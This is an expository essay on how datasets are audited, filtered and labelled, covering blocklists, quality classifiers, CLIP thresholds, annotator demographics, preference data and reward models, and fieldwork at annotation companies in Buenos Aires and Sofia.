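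The audit traces several findings to specific choices. For example, the download tool saves the hidden data that cameras attach to pictures. About 102,000 pictures in the sample had location data, and 28.6% of those that Hong and colleagues examined more closely gave exact coordinates. This suggests that roughly 29 million pictures in the full dataset have exact locations. The makers could have removed all of these locations by changing the tool to discard the hidden data.

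### Filters

A filter applies a rule to determine what stays in a dataset. CommonPool's makers needed filters, as does anyone who collects data on this scale. Auditors find filters harder to study than labels because most of the evidence is in the data that was removed.

The simplest filter is a word blocklist, which removes any text that contains a listed word. ImageNet's search for "slur" in WordNet's definitions was a small blocklist, and it missed hundreds of categories that students later marked as offensive. Blocklists also remove too much. Only 22% of the pictures found by Hong and colleagues' search for résumés were legible résumés that might belong to real people, so a privacy filter based on that search would have deleted mostly other pictures.

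Research on swearing that Yang and colleagues cite found that people's ratings of a word depended heavily on the surrounding dialogue and on the rater's race and gender. A blocklist ignores both, so one that includes an anti-gay slur will delete a page of abuse and also a page on which a gay man describes hearing the word at school. People who are often insulted have more reason to write about insults, so such a filter probably removes more of their harmless writing than other people's.

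A quality classifier is a model that scores text by how much it resembles writing the makers consider good. They might use an encyclopedia as the good examples and random web pages as the rest, train a model to tell them apart, and keep pages that score above a threshold. With equal numbers of each, an ideal classifier would give a page the score

score = g / (g + w),

where g is how common that kind of writing is among the good examples and w is how common it is on the web. Suppose that practical advice between farmers makes up 1% of the encyclopedia and 4% of the web. It scores 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and a threshold of 0.5 removes it all, however accurate the advice is. The score measures resemblance to the chosen examples, so their authors' subjects and style become the standard. The makers can change this standard by choosing other examples, but they may not realise that they have set one.

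For pictures with captions, makers often use a similarity threshold. A model called CLIP converts the picture into one list of numbers, a, and the caption into another, b. The similarity of the two is the cosine of the angle between them,

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Makers keep pairs above some cut-off, on the theory that a low score means the caption does not describe the picture. This works well for a photograph of a dog captioned "buy now". But CLIP learned which words go with which pictures from earlier web data. A family photograph captioned "Auntie Mei at New Year" may score badly because the model has no idea who Auntie Mei is, and a caption in a language that was rare in its training data may score badly even if it is perfect.

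DataComp used this similarity as a measure of image quality. Hong and colleagues found that images with dead links had slightly higher scores, and slightly more faces, than images that still downloaded. The dataset is therefore changing slightly as websites close or block the download tool, even though nobody has chosen a new filter.

CommonPool's face blurring also works by rule, but it hides parts of pictures instead of removing whole pictures. Hong and colleagues compared 400 pictures in which SCRFD had found the face with 400 in which it had not. The missed faces were smaller and darker on average, and Rekognition estimated that they were younger. Darkness was measured by pixel brightness, so it could reflect poor lighting as well as dark skin. Other researchers have found that face detectors work less well on darker skin, so blurring may well protect some groups less, but this comparison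 does not prove it.

Auditors can test whether a filter is unfair to a group by taking material that people have already judged acceptable and comparing how much of it the filter removes from each group. A higher removal rate across all of a group's material is not enough to show unfairness, because that group's pages might contain more spam. The test requires dataset makers to keep a record of what they threw away, or at least to publish the filter so that others can run it on the original data.

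Developers have started to use language models as judges in place of simpler filters. A language model can use context, so it should handle the man remembering a slur better than a blocklist does. But Claude Haiku 5.5's sensitivity to the word "you", described earlier, shows how such a judge can fail. Suppose the newspaper had 1,000 harmless comments without "you" and 1,000 that used it at least four times, and deleted whatever Haiku flagged. At the rates Yue found, 880 of the comments without "you" would remain, but only 490 of those that used it repeatedly. A model trained on the remaining comments would have far fewer examples of people politely addressing one another, even though nobody had decided to remove them.

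### From the data to the model

Finding something in a dataset does not show what it does to a model. Hong and colleagues say that a passport number in the training data may never appear in a model's output. But researchers have prompted Stable Diffusion and Imagen, Google's image generator, with captions from the models' training data and got back nearly identical copies of the original pictures. Researchers can use an audit to decide where to look, but someone still has to test the model.

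The most direct test is to train one model with the material and another without it. CommonPool's makers did this with blurred and unblurred faces and found that the models performed about equally well. ImageNet's team found that blurring faces in the competition images reduced accuracy only marginally. But CommonPool's makers also found that models trained on blurred pictures could still predict people's race and gender much better than chance, so the blurring removed less information than one might expect. Either the models used other clues, such as clothing or surroundings, or they learned from faces that the blurring tool had missed.

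Audits are no better at revealing intentions, as the dispute over JAFFE shows. Denton and colleagues point out that dataset makers' negotiations and assumptions often leave no record, and propose interviewing them and observing laboratories at work. Even with ImageNet, we know the team's motives mainly because its members have talked about them.

Closed datasets are a bigger gap in auditing. Crawford and Paglen describe a project to detect violence using drones, whose makers filmed 25 volunteers pretending to punch and stab one another. The makers did not release the full dataset or say how often the system mistook harmless behaviour for violence. Companies that build large models often do not disclose their training data at all. Open datasets such as CommonPool give some idea of what closed ones probably contain, since much of both comes from the web, but a company's filters may be much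 better or much worse.

Audits mostly embarrass people who share their data. Hong and colleagues worry that their work might encourage developers to become more secretive, though they note that secrecy was already common. Laws that require companies to disclose their training data could make this fairer.

### The case for size

There are good reasons to build large datasets. Before ImageNet, researchers trained models on collections such as PASCAL VOC, which had about 30,000 images. In 2012 a University of Toronto team won ImageNet's competition by a huge margin with a neural network, a type of model that improves greatly with more examples. Hanna and colleagues, who are very critical of ImageNet, credit this result with reviving neural networks. By the competition's last year, 2017, the best accuracy had risen from 71.8% to 97.3%. If ImageNet's makers had carefully considered every picture,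 the dataset would probably have been too small to produce these gains, at least at the time.

Filters also improve datasets. Without the workers' checks, about nine in ten of ImageNet's pictures would have been wrong. Few people would want CommonPool's makers to avoid imposing their values by putting back the pornography they removed. Every filter removes some things it should keep and keeps some it should remove. But declining to set a threshold is also a choice, and it keeps everything, including the kind of abuse material that Thiel found in LAION-5B.

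The usual excuse for not checking is cost. Crawford and Paglen say that ImageNet's workers sorted an average of 50 images a minute. At that rate, looking once at each picture in CommonPool would take about 4.3 million hours, or more than 2,000 years of full-time work. At $15 an hour, the work would cost about $64 million, which a large AI company could afford but a university team could not.

Checking a sample takes much less work. Hong and colleagues had to look at only 1,445 pictures to show that the face blurring was failing on a large scale. Even at five pictures a minute, that takes about five hours. CommonPool's makers had already compared the same two face detectors, so they could have run this check before they released the dataset.

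## Experiments on who labels and by what instructions

Auditors start from finished labels, so they cannot see how other annotators would have labeled the same material. Researchers can test this by giving the same comments to different people, and can test the effect of instructions by giving similar people different ones. A short calculation shows how much the labels could depend on who is chosen.

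Suppose that members of group A call the pothole comment toxic with probability 0.7 and members of group B with probability 0.3. The newspaper draws five annotators independently from a pool and goes with the majority. If a is the share of the pool that belongs to group A, a randomly drawn annotator answers "toxic" with probability

p = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − a).

The comment gets the label "toxic" if three, four or five annotators give that answer, which happens with probability

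10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The 10 is the number of ways to pick three people out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick four. In a pool that is 80% B, p is 0.38, so the three terms are about 0.21, 0.06 and 0.01, for a total of 28%.

| Pool | One annotator says "toxic" | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All B | 30% | 16% | under 1% |
| 80% B, 20% A | 38% | 28% | under 1% |
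| Half and half | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All A | 70% | 84% | over 99% |

Nobody in this example is careless, and the comment stays the same. Replacing the mostly-B pool with an all-A pool raises the chance that a single annotator answers "toxic" by 32 percentage points, but it raises the chance of a "toxic" label by more than 50 points. Hiring more annotators, the usual fix for unreliable labels, exaggerates the difference further, because with 101 annotators the label almost always follows the larger group. The newspaper could avoid the exaggeration by publishing the share of "toxic" votes, though that share would still depend on whom it hired.

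The probabilities are invented, and real groups may differ much less. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes jury learning, a method that lets developers see how juries of different demographic makeup would judge the same content. Changing the jury altered 14% of toxicity classifications, which is enough to matter to the people whose comments a website removes, though most classifications stayed the same.

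### Beliefs and identity

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, recruited 641 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk. Each rated the same 15 posts from 1 to 5 for how offensive and how racist they seemed. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people. Five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and contained neither prejudice nor swearing. Five contained swearing not aimed at any group. Participants then answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a standard scale of racist beliefs that covers resentment of minorities and denial that racial inequality exists.

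The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings associated with the trait.

| Trait of the annotator | Prejudiced posts, rated as racist | African American English, rated as racist | Swearing, rated as offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
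| Traditional values | −0.24 | not significant | 0.25 |

Racist beliefs are associated with about a third of the variation in how racist people found the prejudiced posts. This is a large effect, but part of it is close to circular. One post says that anti-Black racism is not a big deal, and people who score high on the scale of racist beliefs roughly agree, so we would expect them not to call the post racist. The result still matters to a requester, because these people will label such posts differently from everyone else.

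The result for African American English is much weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. A correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and Sap and colleagues found no significant link for ratings of offensiveness. Their second study gives better evidence. In it, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rating each post. Conservatives rated the posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, but these posts, unlike the five in the first study, could include swearing and reclaimed slurs.

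Race mattered less than Sap and colleagues had expected. In the first study, Black participants rated the prejudiced posts 3.85 for offensiveness on average and white participants rated them 3.59, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts. Race did not affect ratings of African American English in either study. A pool balanced by race could therefore still lean heavily towards one set of beliefs. In the first study, 59% of participants were liberal and 29% were conservative.

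Conservatives were more lenient than liberals about prejudice but stricter about swearing. In a dataset with plenty of both, the two groups might look about equally strict on average while disagreeing about which comments to remove.

Sap and colleagues also compared their participants' ratings with scores from Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity service. For the prejudiced posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. They conclude that Perspective seems to underestimate prejudice much as the first group does. The difference between the correlations narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and they call the comparison a pilot. The difference may also have arisen because people low in racist beliefs probably rated nearly all of these posts as very racist, which would limit how strongly their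 ratings could correlate with any score.

### A hundred annotators for each conversation

Most datasets have three to five annotators per item, which is too few to compare groups of annotators on a single item. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 104 people in the United States each judge the same 350 conversations between a chatbot and people who were trying to provoke it. The annotators answered 16 safety questions on subjects such as harm, unfair bias and misinformation. If someone answered "yes" to any of them, Aroyo and colleagues counted that person as finding the conversation unsafe.

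Under this rule, a "yes" to any of the 16 questions marks a conversation as unsafe. Someone who clicked "yes" by mistake on 2% of the questions would therefore label 28% of harmless conversations unsafe (1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28). Overall, 33% of the judgements were "unsafe", and some of those may have resulted from such mistakes.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed these ratings together with those of 990 other conversations. In one conversation, a person proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answered that it would be there when they returned. Of the 25 white annotators, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black annotators. By the formula above, a majority vote of five white annotators would label it unsafe about 25% of the time, and a majority vote of five Black annotators about 84%.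 The invented probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 are fairly realistic for this conversation, though Homan and colleagues picked it as an illustration.

Across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues found no clear difference by race alone or by gender alone, but they did find differences for combinations of the two. East Asian women were about half as likely as white men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to. The researchers call such effects strong, but I would not base a policy for hiring annotators on them. The pool contained only 24 East Asian annotators, men and women together, and adding the combinations to the statistical model raised the share of variation attributed to demographics and the phase of data collection only from 28.1% to 29.7%. The effect of age is even harder to use, because older annotators gave fewer "safe" ratings according to the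 paper's text but fewer "unsafe" ratings according to a figure caption.

Two groups of annotators can rate one conversation very differently and still show no difference on average if they are strict about different things, as liberals and conservatives were in Sap and colleagues' study. A requester who tests only for average differences could miss the conversations where the choice of annotators matters most.

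The disagreement between annotators and experts was much more lopsided. Google's own safety experts, who write guidelines for annotators, also labelled the 350 conversations and disagreed with the majority of annotators on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on only 4%. Carelessness alone would probably not produce this pattern. The experts may have recognised dangers that the annotators missed, or they may have thought it worse to miss an unsafe answer than to flag a safe one. In an ordinary project, the company would use the experts' labels as ground truth and count the majority as wrong.

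Aroyo and colleagues started with 123 annotators and removed 19 for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Their figures imply that they removed 14 of the 61 men and 5 of the 62 women. The men may have been less careful, but Homan and colleagues report that the team also treated unusually frequent disagreement with other annotators as a warning sign. The team then checked each flagged annotator by hand, which helps, but disagreement is still an awkward reason to suspect someone when the dataset is meant to preserve it.

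### Small and missing differences

Differences tend to be smaller on more ordinary material. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) describes POPQUORN, a dataset for which 262 people, chosen to match the US population by sex, age and race, each rated about 50 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. Another 506 people rated emails for politeness. Men and women did not differ significantly in their offensiveness ratings. Compared with Asian annotators, Black annotators rated the same comments 0.18 points higher and Hispanic annotators 0.41 points lower. People aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25.

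Some of this may come from how people use a rating scale. Black annotators also rated the emails 0.19 points more polite than Asian annotators did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.25 points more polite than the youngest group did. These groups may find comments more offensive and emails more polite, or they may just tend to pick higher numbers. Reversing the scale for half the annotators would distinguish the two explanations.

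The differences are also less certain than they appear. Pei and Jurgens accounted for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some annotators being generally stricter. Their method therefore treats 50 ratings by one person much like single ratings by 50 people. If general strictness made up 10% of the remaining variation, the margins of error should be about 2.4 times as wide (√(1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 2.4). The difference of 0.18 points could then easily be chance, while the difference of 0.41 would still just exceed its margin of error.

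Pei and Jurgens also suspect that white people did most of the original labelling of these comments. Their evidence is that the original scores have a correlation of 0.66 with the average ratings of white participants, but only about 0.4 with those of Black or Asian participants. However, most people in a sample that matches the US population are white, so the white averages combine more ratings, and averaging removes noise. Suppose that every group's single ratings correlate with the original scores at 0.4, and with one another at 0.29, which is the level of agreement Pei and Jurgens measured. An average of six such ratings would correlate with the original scores at

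0.4 × √(6 / (1 + 5 × 0.29)) ≈ 0.63.

The number of ratings could therefore explain nearly all of the gap.

Demographic differences appeared even in reading comprehension, where people in their early fifties did better than people under 26. Those questions had correct answers, so the gap presumably has little to do with values. A difference between groups therefore does not by itself show that they hold different standards.

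In *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, Biester, Sharma and colleagues compared how men and women labeled four existing datasets. These covered emotions in headlines, similarity between words, positive or negative sentiment, and whether a writer believed a statement. The researchers shuffled the gender labels among annotators thousands of times to see how often chance alone produced a gap as large as the real one. The only significant difference was that men chose the middle options for sentiment, such as "somewhat negative", more often than women did. Annotators did not agree more with their own gender than with the other.

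The strength of this null result varies by dataset. The word dataset includes words chosen because men and women tend to associate them differently, and 353 people labelled it, so a real difference had a good chance of showing up. The headlines had only three male and three female annotators. Six people can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the most extreme gap would turn up by chance in one split out of ten, which is too often for any result from the headlines to be convincing. Biester and colleagues point out that these tasks are less closely tied to identity than hate speech is, and that their findings do not extend to every task.

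Even where groups differ, knowing someone's group helps little in predicting how that person will label. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using models that predict how each annotator will label toxic content. Adding components for annotators' sociodemographic groups did not significantly improve the models. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what holds for a group on average explains what its members do.

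The gaps are small enough to make this unsurprising. Sap and colleagues found a gap of 0.30 standard deviations between Black and white participants' ratings of how offensive prejudiced posts were. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. Knowing a person's age or race adds even less to a model's predictions once it has learned from that person's own labels. But requesters usually choose a pool before they have seen anyone's labels, and a modest average difference can still shift the results. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.7 and 0.3, a majority of five people from group A would call the comment toxic 59% of the time, and a majority from group B 41%.

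These findings fit poorly with the strongest claims about majority voting. Munir and colleagues write that it "typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective". The experiments support the narrower claim that it favours whichever view is most common in the pool, on items where views differ. The review by Munir and colleagues is also a poor guide to how often that happens. A paper could pass the first round of screening by using terms such as "positionality" and "epistemic justice", so the search favoured authors who already doubted consensus. More than half of the 30,897 papers the reviewers started with came from NeurIPS, but they applied a stricter filter to those, and only 18 of the final 346 papers were from NeurIPS.

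If demographics predict individuals badly, a requester might do better predicting which items people will dispute. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, tried both approaches on arguments that annotators had labelled with the values behind them, such as achievement or personal security. When they modelled each of four annotators and flagged an argument if the predicted labels differed, the method scored at most 0.36 out of 1, below the 0.51 for random guessing. A model trained to predict disagreement directly scored 0.80. It did best on the values that people disputed least, so it may work poorly where a requester needs it most. Still, the newspaper could use such a tool to send the pothole comment to twenty annotators and a plain insult to three.

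### Opinions and rules

All of this assumes that requesters want annotators' own views. Röttger and colleagues call instructions descriptive if they invite such views and prescriptive if they impose one standard. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, a survey of the field, explains that prescriptive instructions discourage subjectivity in order to capture a specific belief or policy.

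The opening calculation gives a different result under a prescriptive rule. Suppose the newspaper tells everyone that ridicule counts as toxic, and members of both groups apply the rule to the pothole comment correctly 95% of the time. A majority of five will then call the comment toxic 99.9% of the time, whatever the mix of annotators in the pool. If the newspaper tells everyone that ridicule does not count, the figure falls to 0.1%. In both cases the annotators' values have almost no influence, and whoever wrote the rule effectively decides the label, even though it appears to come from a vote of five people.

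High agreement under a prescriptive rule therefore shows that the rule was clear and that annotators followed it. It isn't evidence that they agree with the rule, or that readers would. Röttger and colleagues found higher agreement under detailed guidelines, but that didn't mean anyone had changed their mind about hate speech.

This is proper when the requester has the authority to set the standard, as a newspaper does for its own comment pages. It becomes misleading when somebody reuses the labels as a record of what people in general find toxic. The opposite mistake is to ask for opinions and then treat minority answers as errors. Users of a dataset can avoid both mistakes if its makers publish the labelling instructions.

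Prescriptive rules also leave some room for annotators' own views. Sap and colleagues note that many hate-speech datasets came with detailed definitions, and that some of their makers had chosen annotators for their liberal views. Researchers have still found bias against African American English in some of these datasets. A definition might exempt reclaimed slurs, for example, but the annotator has to guess who is speaking.

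Parmar and colleagues have studied how instructions can also steer annotators in ways the requester did not intend. Suppose the newspaper illustrates "toxic" with three insults to politicians. Annotators may become quick to flag the pothole comment and slow to flag a sneer at a neighbour's accent, though the written definition covers both equally. Recruiting different annotators would not correct this, because they would all read the same examples.

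### From a comparison to a reward

Developers of language models also collect preference data, in which an annotator reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. They commonly use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. According to a standard formula, the probability that an annotator prefers answer X to answer Y is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_X − r_Y))).

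Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. If a share s of annotators prefer X, the best-fitting gap between X's score and the alternative's is ln(s / (1 − s)).

Suppose 70% of group A and 30% of group B prefer a cautious answer to a medical question over a blunt one. In a pool that is 80% B and 20% A, the share preferring the cautious answer is 0.38, and its score minus the blunt answer's is −0.49, so the blunt answer scores higher. In a pool that is all A, the difference is +0.85, so the cautious answer scores higher. The reward model stores only the scores, not who preferred which answer.

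The next step, adjusting the language model to produce answers with higher scores, can exaggerate the difference, much as majority voting does. Developers usually include a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. In the idealised version of this method, the adjustment multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a gap of 0.49 multiplies the odds by about 134. A model that used to give the two answers equally often would then give the blunt one more than 99% of the time, although 38% of annotators preferred the other. Real training doesn't fully reach this result, but it moves the model in the same direction. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) object to pooling judgements into a single reward because it flattens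 disagreement about values, and this example supports their objection.

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, tried to find out which values such datasets contain. Five researchers sorted 6,501 items from a preference dataset published by Anthropic into seven categories. About 37% went under "information seeking" and 31% under "wisdom and knowledge", while "justice and human and animal rights" came last with 3%. The team then trained a model on these labels and used it to classify all of that dataset and two others. The model chose the right category for 84% of the 500 results they checked by hand.

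| Category | Anthropic, chosen answers | Anthropic, rejected answers | OpenAI WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues worry that models trained on such data will handle questions of justice badly. They may be right, but the table describes what people asked about more than what annotators valued. A request for the nearest place to get a flu vaccine counts as "information seeking" whichever answer the annotator chooses. A reward model learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, and the first two columns are nearly identical. For the other two datasets, the team classified only one answer to each question, so it could not compare chosen answers with rejected ones.

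When a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, an annotator chose an answer that proposed calling women "Wombo". The annotator may have picked it only because the other answer was worse. A reward model learns to prefer the chosen answer either way, so developers may want to let annotators reject both.

Researchers could test whether the choice of annotators changes a chatbot by training two versions on the same pairs of answers, each with a different group's preferences. Preference datasets that record who made each choice, such as PRISM and Meta's Community Alignment (2025), make this possible. There is already some evidence from simpler models. Goyal and colleagues found differences between the ratings of African American, LGBTQ and other annotators, and according to Aroyo and colleagues, these differences also affected how well models trained on the ratings performed.

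### Language models as annotators

Requesters increasingly give the work to language models, which are cheap and can work without breaks. But one model's answers to the same question are not independent in the way that five people's are. If a model calls the pothole comment toxic with probability 0.3 each time, asking it 101 times and taking the majority produces "toxic" less than 1% of the time, just as with an all-B pool. Repetition makes the label more consistent without adding anyone else's view. Using one model is therefore like hiring one person with unknown opinions to label everything. In Yue's experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged far more comments than the human annotators had.

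Researchers have begun to use the datasets described above to study whose judgements language models reproduce. *SimBench*, a 2025 test of how well these models simulate human behaviour, includes the 990 conversations from DICES. It averages 72 human answers per question, so researchers can compare a model with the whole spread of opinion, not just the majority view. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) uses POPQUORN to study which demographic groups a model's ratings resemble.

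Such resemblances should be interpreted carefully because POPQUORN's groups differ by only a few tenths of a point, so a model that rates comments sensibly will resemble all of them. The 2024 study also sampled only three ratings per comment, usually too few to show how several groups rated the same comment. Differences by type of content would be more informative, for example if a model agreed with liberals about prejudice and with conservatives about swearing.

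The studies that Munir and colleagues review suggest some leanings of this kind. In one, on subtle sexism, automated judges favoured the perspective of managers and other decision-makers over that of the people affected. In others, language models underestimated how demeaning disabled people found certain remarks. The review gives no effect sizes for these findings, so it is hard to tell whether the leanings are as large as the differences between human annotators.

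Many requesters keep people involved by asking them to check a model's labels. Munir and colleagues report that people tend to accept a plausible suggestion instead of doing the extra work of disagreeing. Suppose a model mislabels 10% of comments and the checkers correct a quarter of those mistakes. Then 7.5% of the labels in the finished dataset will still be wrong, though its makers can truthfully say that humans verified all of them. The effect is harder to detect on disputed comments, because an annotator who would have said "not toxic" can accept "toxic" without making an obvious mistake. A requester could measure this effect by hiding the model's label from a random half of the checkers.

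But hiding the label would not guarantee honest opinions. Munir and colleagues also report that annotators who fear losing their pay suppress their own views and try to guess what the requester wants.

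## Interviews and fieldwork on who decides what a label means

A label looks the same whether the annotator gave a sincere opinion or guessed what the requester wanted, so researchers have to watch annotators work and ask them about it to find out which they did. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, spent several weeks at two companies that label images for clients. They concluded that the wishes of clients and managers shape labels far more than annotators' opinions do.

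### Two companies

Miceli and colleagues studied two annotation companies. One, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 data workers in June 2019, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods. It gave annotators steady work at $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum in Argentina, which left them well below the poverty line. The other, in Sofia, had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, nearly all of them refugees from the Middle East, and paid the freelancers per picture or per label. Both practised "impact sourcing", which means hiring people from poor or vulnerable groups to provide services at very competitive prices. The researchers also interviewed managers at three larger annotation companies and four employees of a Berlin company that uses labelled images, for 24 interviews in all.

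They preferred companies with clear hierarchies, where they could trace a decision to a person, and they expected tensions over power to be more visible among vulnerable workers. That makes sense for a study of how authority works, but like the divorce study that took its sample from a clinic, it cannot show how common the pattern is elsewhere.

### Is an SUV a car?

A large Argentine corporation asked the Buenos Aires company to count and classify the vehicles entering a petrol station on video. It had given the same test to several annotation companies and planned to sign a contract with the best. Unusually, it let the companies choose the categories, as long as these were logical and did not overlap.

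Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst started on the first hour of footage together. Some lost count of the vehicles within minutes, so the team leader suggested agreeing on categories first and giving each annotator one to count. They quickly chose cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. While counting, the annotators proposed adding pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and the team leader and the analyst approved. The team was then unsure whether an SUV counted as a car.

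On an ordinary project, the question would have gone up the hierarchy from the annotator to the reviewer, the team leader, the quality department and finally the contact person at the client. The answer would have come back down the same way, and everyone would have applied it. The reviewer, whom the researchers call Elisabeth, remembered an earlier project on which she had been certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it. She concluded that she had been "wrong all along", not that the client saw things differently.

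This time the client had given no answer. "We try to guess what the client would value the most", the quality analyst explained. SUVs probably belonged with cars if the client wanted to know how many families stopped for petrol, but probably not if it wanted to know how many vehicles had large fuel tanks. Several team members worried that they did not know what the client expected.

Cost also influenced the count. Giving each annotator one category saved a lot of time, but the analyst wondered how anyone would check the results and thought the client would refuse to pay for a second count. The arrangement also makes the SUV problem harder to notice, because only one person counts each category and mistakes don't show up as disagreements. If the person counting cars and the person counting SUVs both include the same vehicle, the total is one too high, and if each leaves it to the other, the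 total is one too low.

Someone who received the finished dataset would see cars and SUVs as separate categories. Miceli and colleagues found that companies kept no record of who had made such decisions or why, so the user could not tell whether the distinction came from the annotators, the quality department or the client. The annotators proposed this one, so they had more influence than the researchers' general conclusion would suggest, but they used it to please a company that had not told them what it wanted.

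### Seven ethnicities

Clients usually give annotators much less room to decide. A computer vision company emailed the Sofia team short instructions for labelling faces in everyday photos. For each face, annotators had to choose a sex, an age group and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. No category covered Middle Eastern people, although nearly all the workers at the Sofia company came from the Middle East.

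The annotators told the researchers the work was straightforward. Ali, who managed the project, said nobody had asked him any questions about it. Eva, the company's founder, said that when in doubt they would ask the client and "usually obey everything that they say". She considered the project one of her most controversial, but thought clients would not want to spend time or money on moral questions. An intern suspected that clients preferred a supplier "that doesn't ask too many questions".

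Miceli and colleagues explain the annotators' acceptance of the seven ethnicities using the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's concept of "symbolic power", the authority to impose a classification that people then take for granted as part of the natural order. On this view, the annotators raised no objection because the categories seemed self-evident to them.

The Sofia freelancers may have said "It's easy" for more practical reasons. They had short deadlines and earned nothing for raising objections. Many also had limited English, the language of the interviews, and the founder had chosen whom the researchers would meet. Someone in that position might tell a visitor the work was easy, whatever they thought of the categories. The labels come out the same in either case, but the remedy differs. Training annotators to question categories might help if they take them for granted, but it would achieve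 little if they already have doubts and are in no position to raise them.

The researchers also saw clients mostly from the perspective of the people working for them. The Berlin company was not a customer of either firm, so nobody could tell the researchers why the list had those seven ethnicities. The client may have thought carefully about where it would sell its software, or it may have copied the list from an older dataset.

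### Bias or power

Miceli and Yang developed the argument further with Julian Posada in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (2021), which argues that calling such problems "bias" hides the question of who has power over the data. One of their examples is Facebook's policy that users must give their real names. In 2015 its software failed to recognise the names of hundreds of Indigenous people in North America as real, and cancelled their accounts. An engineer who sees this as bias would add more Indigenous names to the training data. That might restore the accounts, but Facebook would still be deciding what a real name is, and nobody would have asked whether it needs the policy.

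In this essay, Miceli and colleagues particularly object to research that treats annotators' opinions as contaminating the data. This research assumes that every item has a true label, that annotators are free enough to depart from it, and that the data get worse when they do. The petrol station case fits poorly with the first two assumptions. The question about SUVs had no correct answer until somebody chose a purpose for the count, and the annotators used what freedom they had to anticipate the client's choice.

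The idea that some complaints about bias are really disputes over standards leaves open who gets to settle them. This work usefully addresses that question, but it does not establish which standard is right. An insurer that pays for labels of damaged cars has a good reason to define "severe damage" itself, and a definition would not be better just because someone less powerful wrote it. Outsiders also often learn that something is wrong through research on bias. Miceli and colleagues themselves cite Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that commercial software misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women up to 44 times as often as that of lighter-skinned men.

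Miceli and colleagues' better argument is about systems that work well. A government that persecutes a minority can do more harm with face recognition that identifies the minority's members accurately than with software that confuses them. Collecting more photographs of them would make the software less biased but more dangerous. But the paper's further claim that data "always remains biased" is again trivial, because it applies equally to the insurer and the government.

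### What annotators still decide

Scheuerman, who led the study of image-dataset papers, later worked with colleagues on *How Data Workers Shape Datasets* (2025). They interviewed and observed freelancers and outsourcing-company employees who collect and label data about people, such as demographic categories and clothing. Clients expect these workers to be quick and objective, but the researchers found that workers' own social positions influenced what they collected and how they labelled it. Social biases could enter the data when a client's instructions ignored that influence.

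Both patterns appear in the Sofia face project. The client defined an "old woman" as over 65, but Ali decided which women looked that old by zooming in on the skin around their eyes, where the researcher could barely see any wrinkles. He also remembered the category "woman" as starting at 15, though the email said 16. The client also wanted five freely chosen keywords for each picture. The annotator who supplied them found them "pretty obvious", but someone else might have found five different words obvious.

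Much of the conflict between the two accounts therefore comes from looking at different stages. Clients mostly choose the categories, while workers choose which one fits a particular face, and those who collect data also choose whose face to photograph. The accounts still conflict over how much of a worker's judgement survives instructions and quality checks. Miceli and colleagues say annotators' views usually give way to the client's, whereas the later study calls data workers "far from impartial". The answer probably depends on the label, since two people from different countries will usually agree on which part of a car is the door but may not agree on who looks Latino.

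Interviews cannot measure how large either influence is. Measuring that would require two teams to label the same faces under two sets of instructions, and researchers would still have to test how the differences in labels affect a model.

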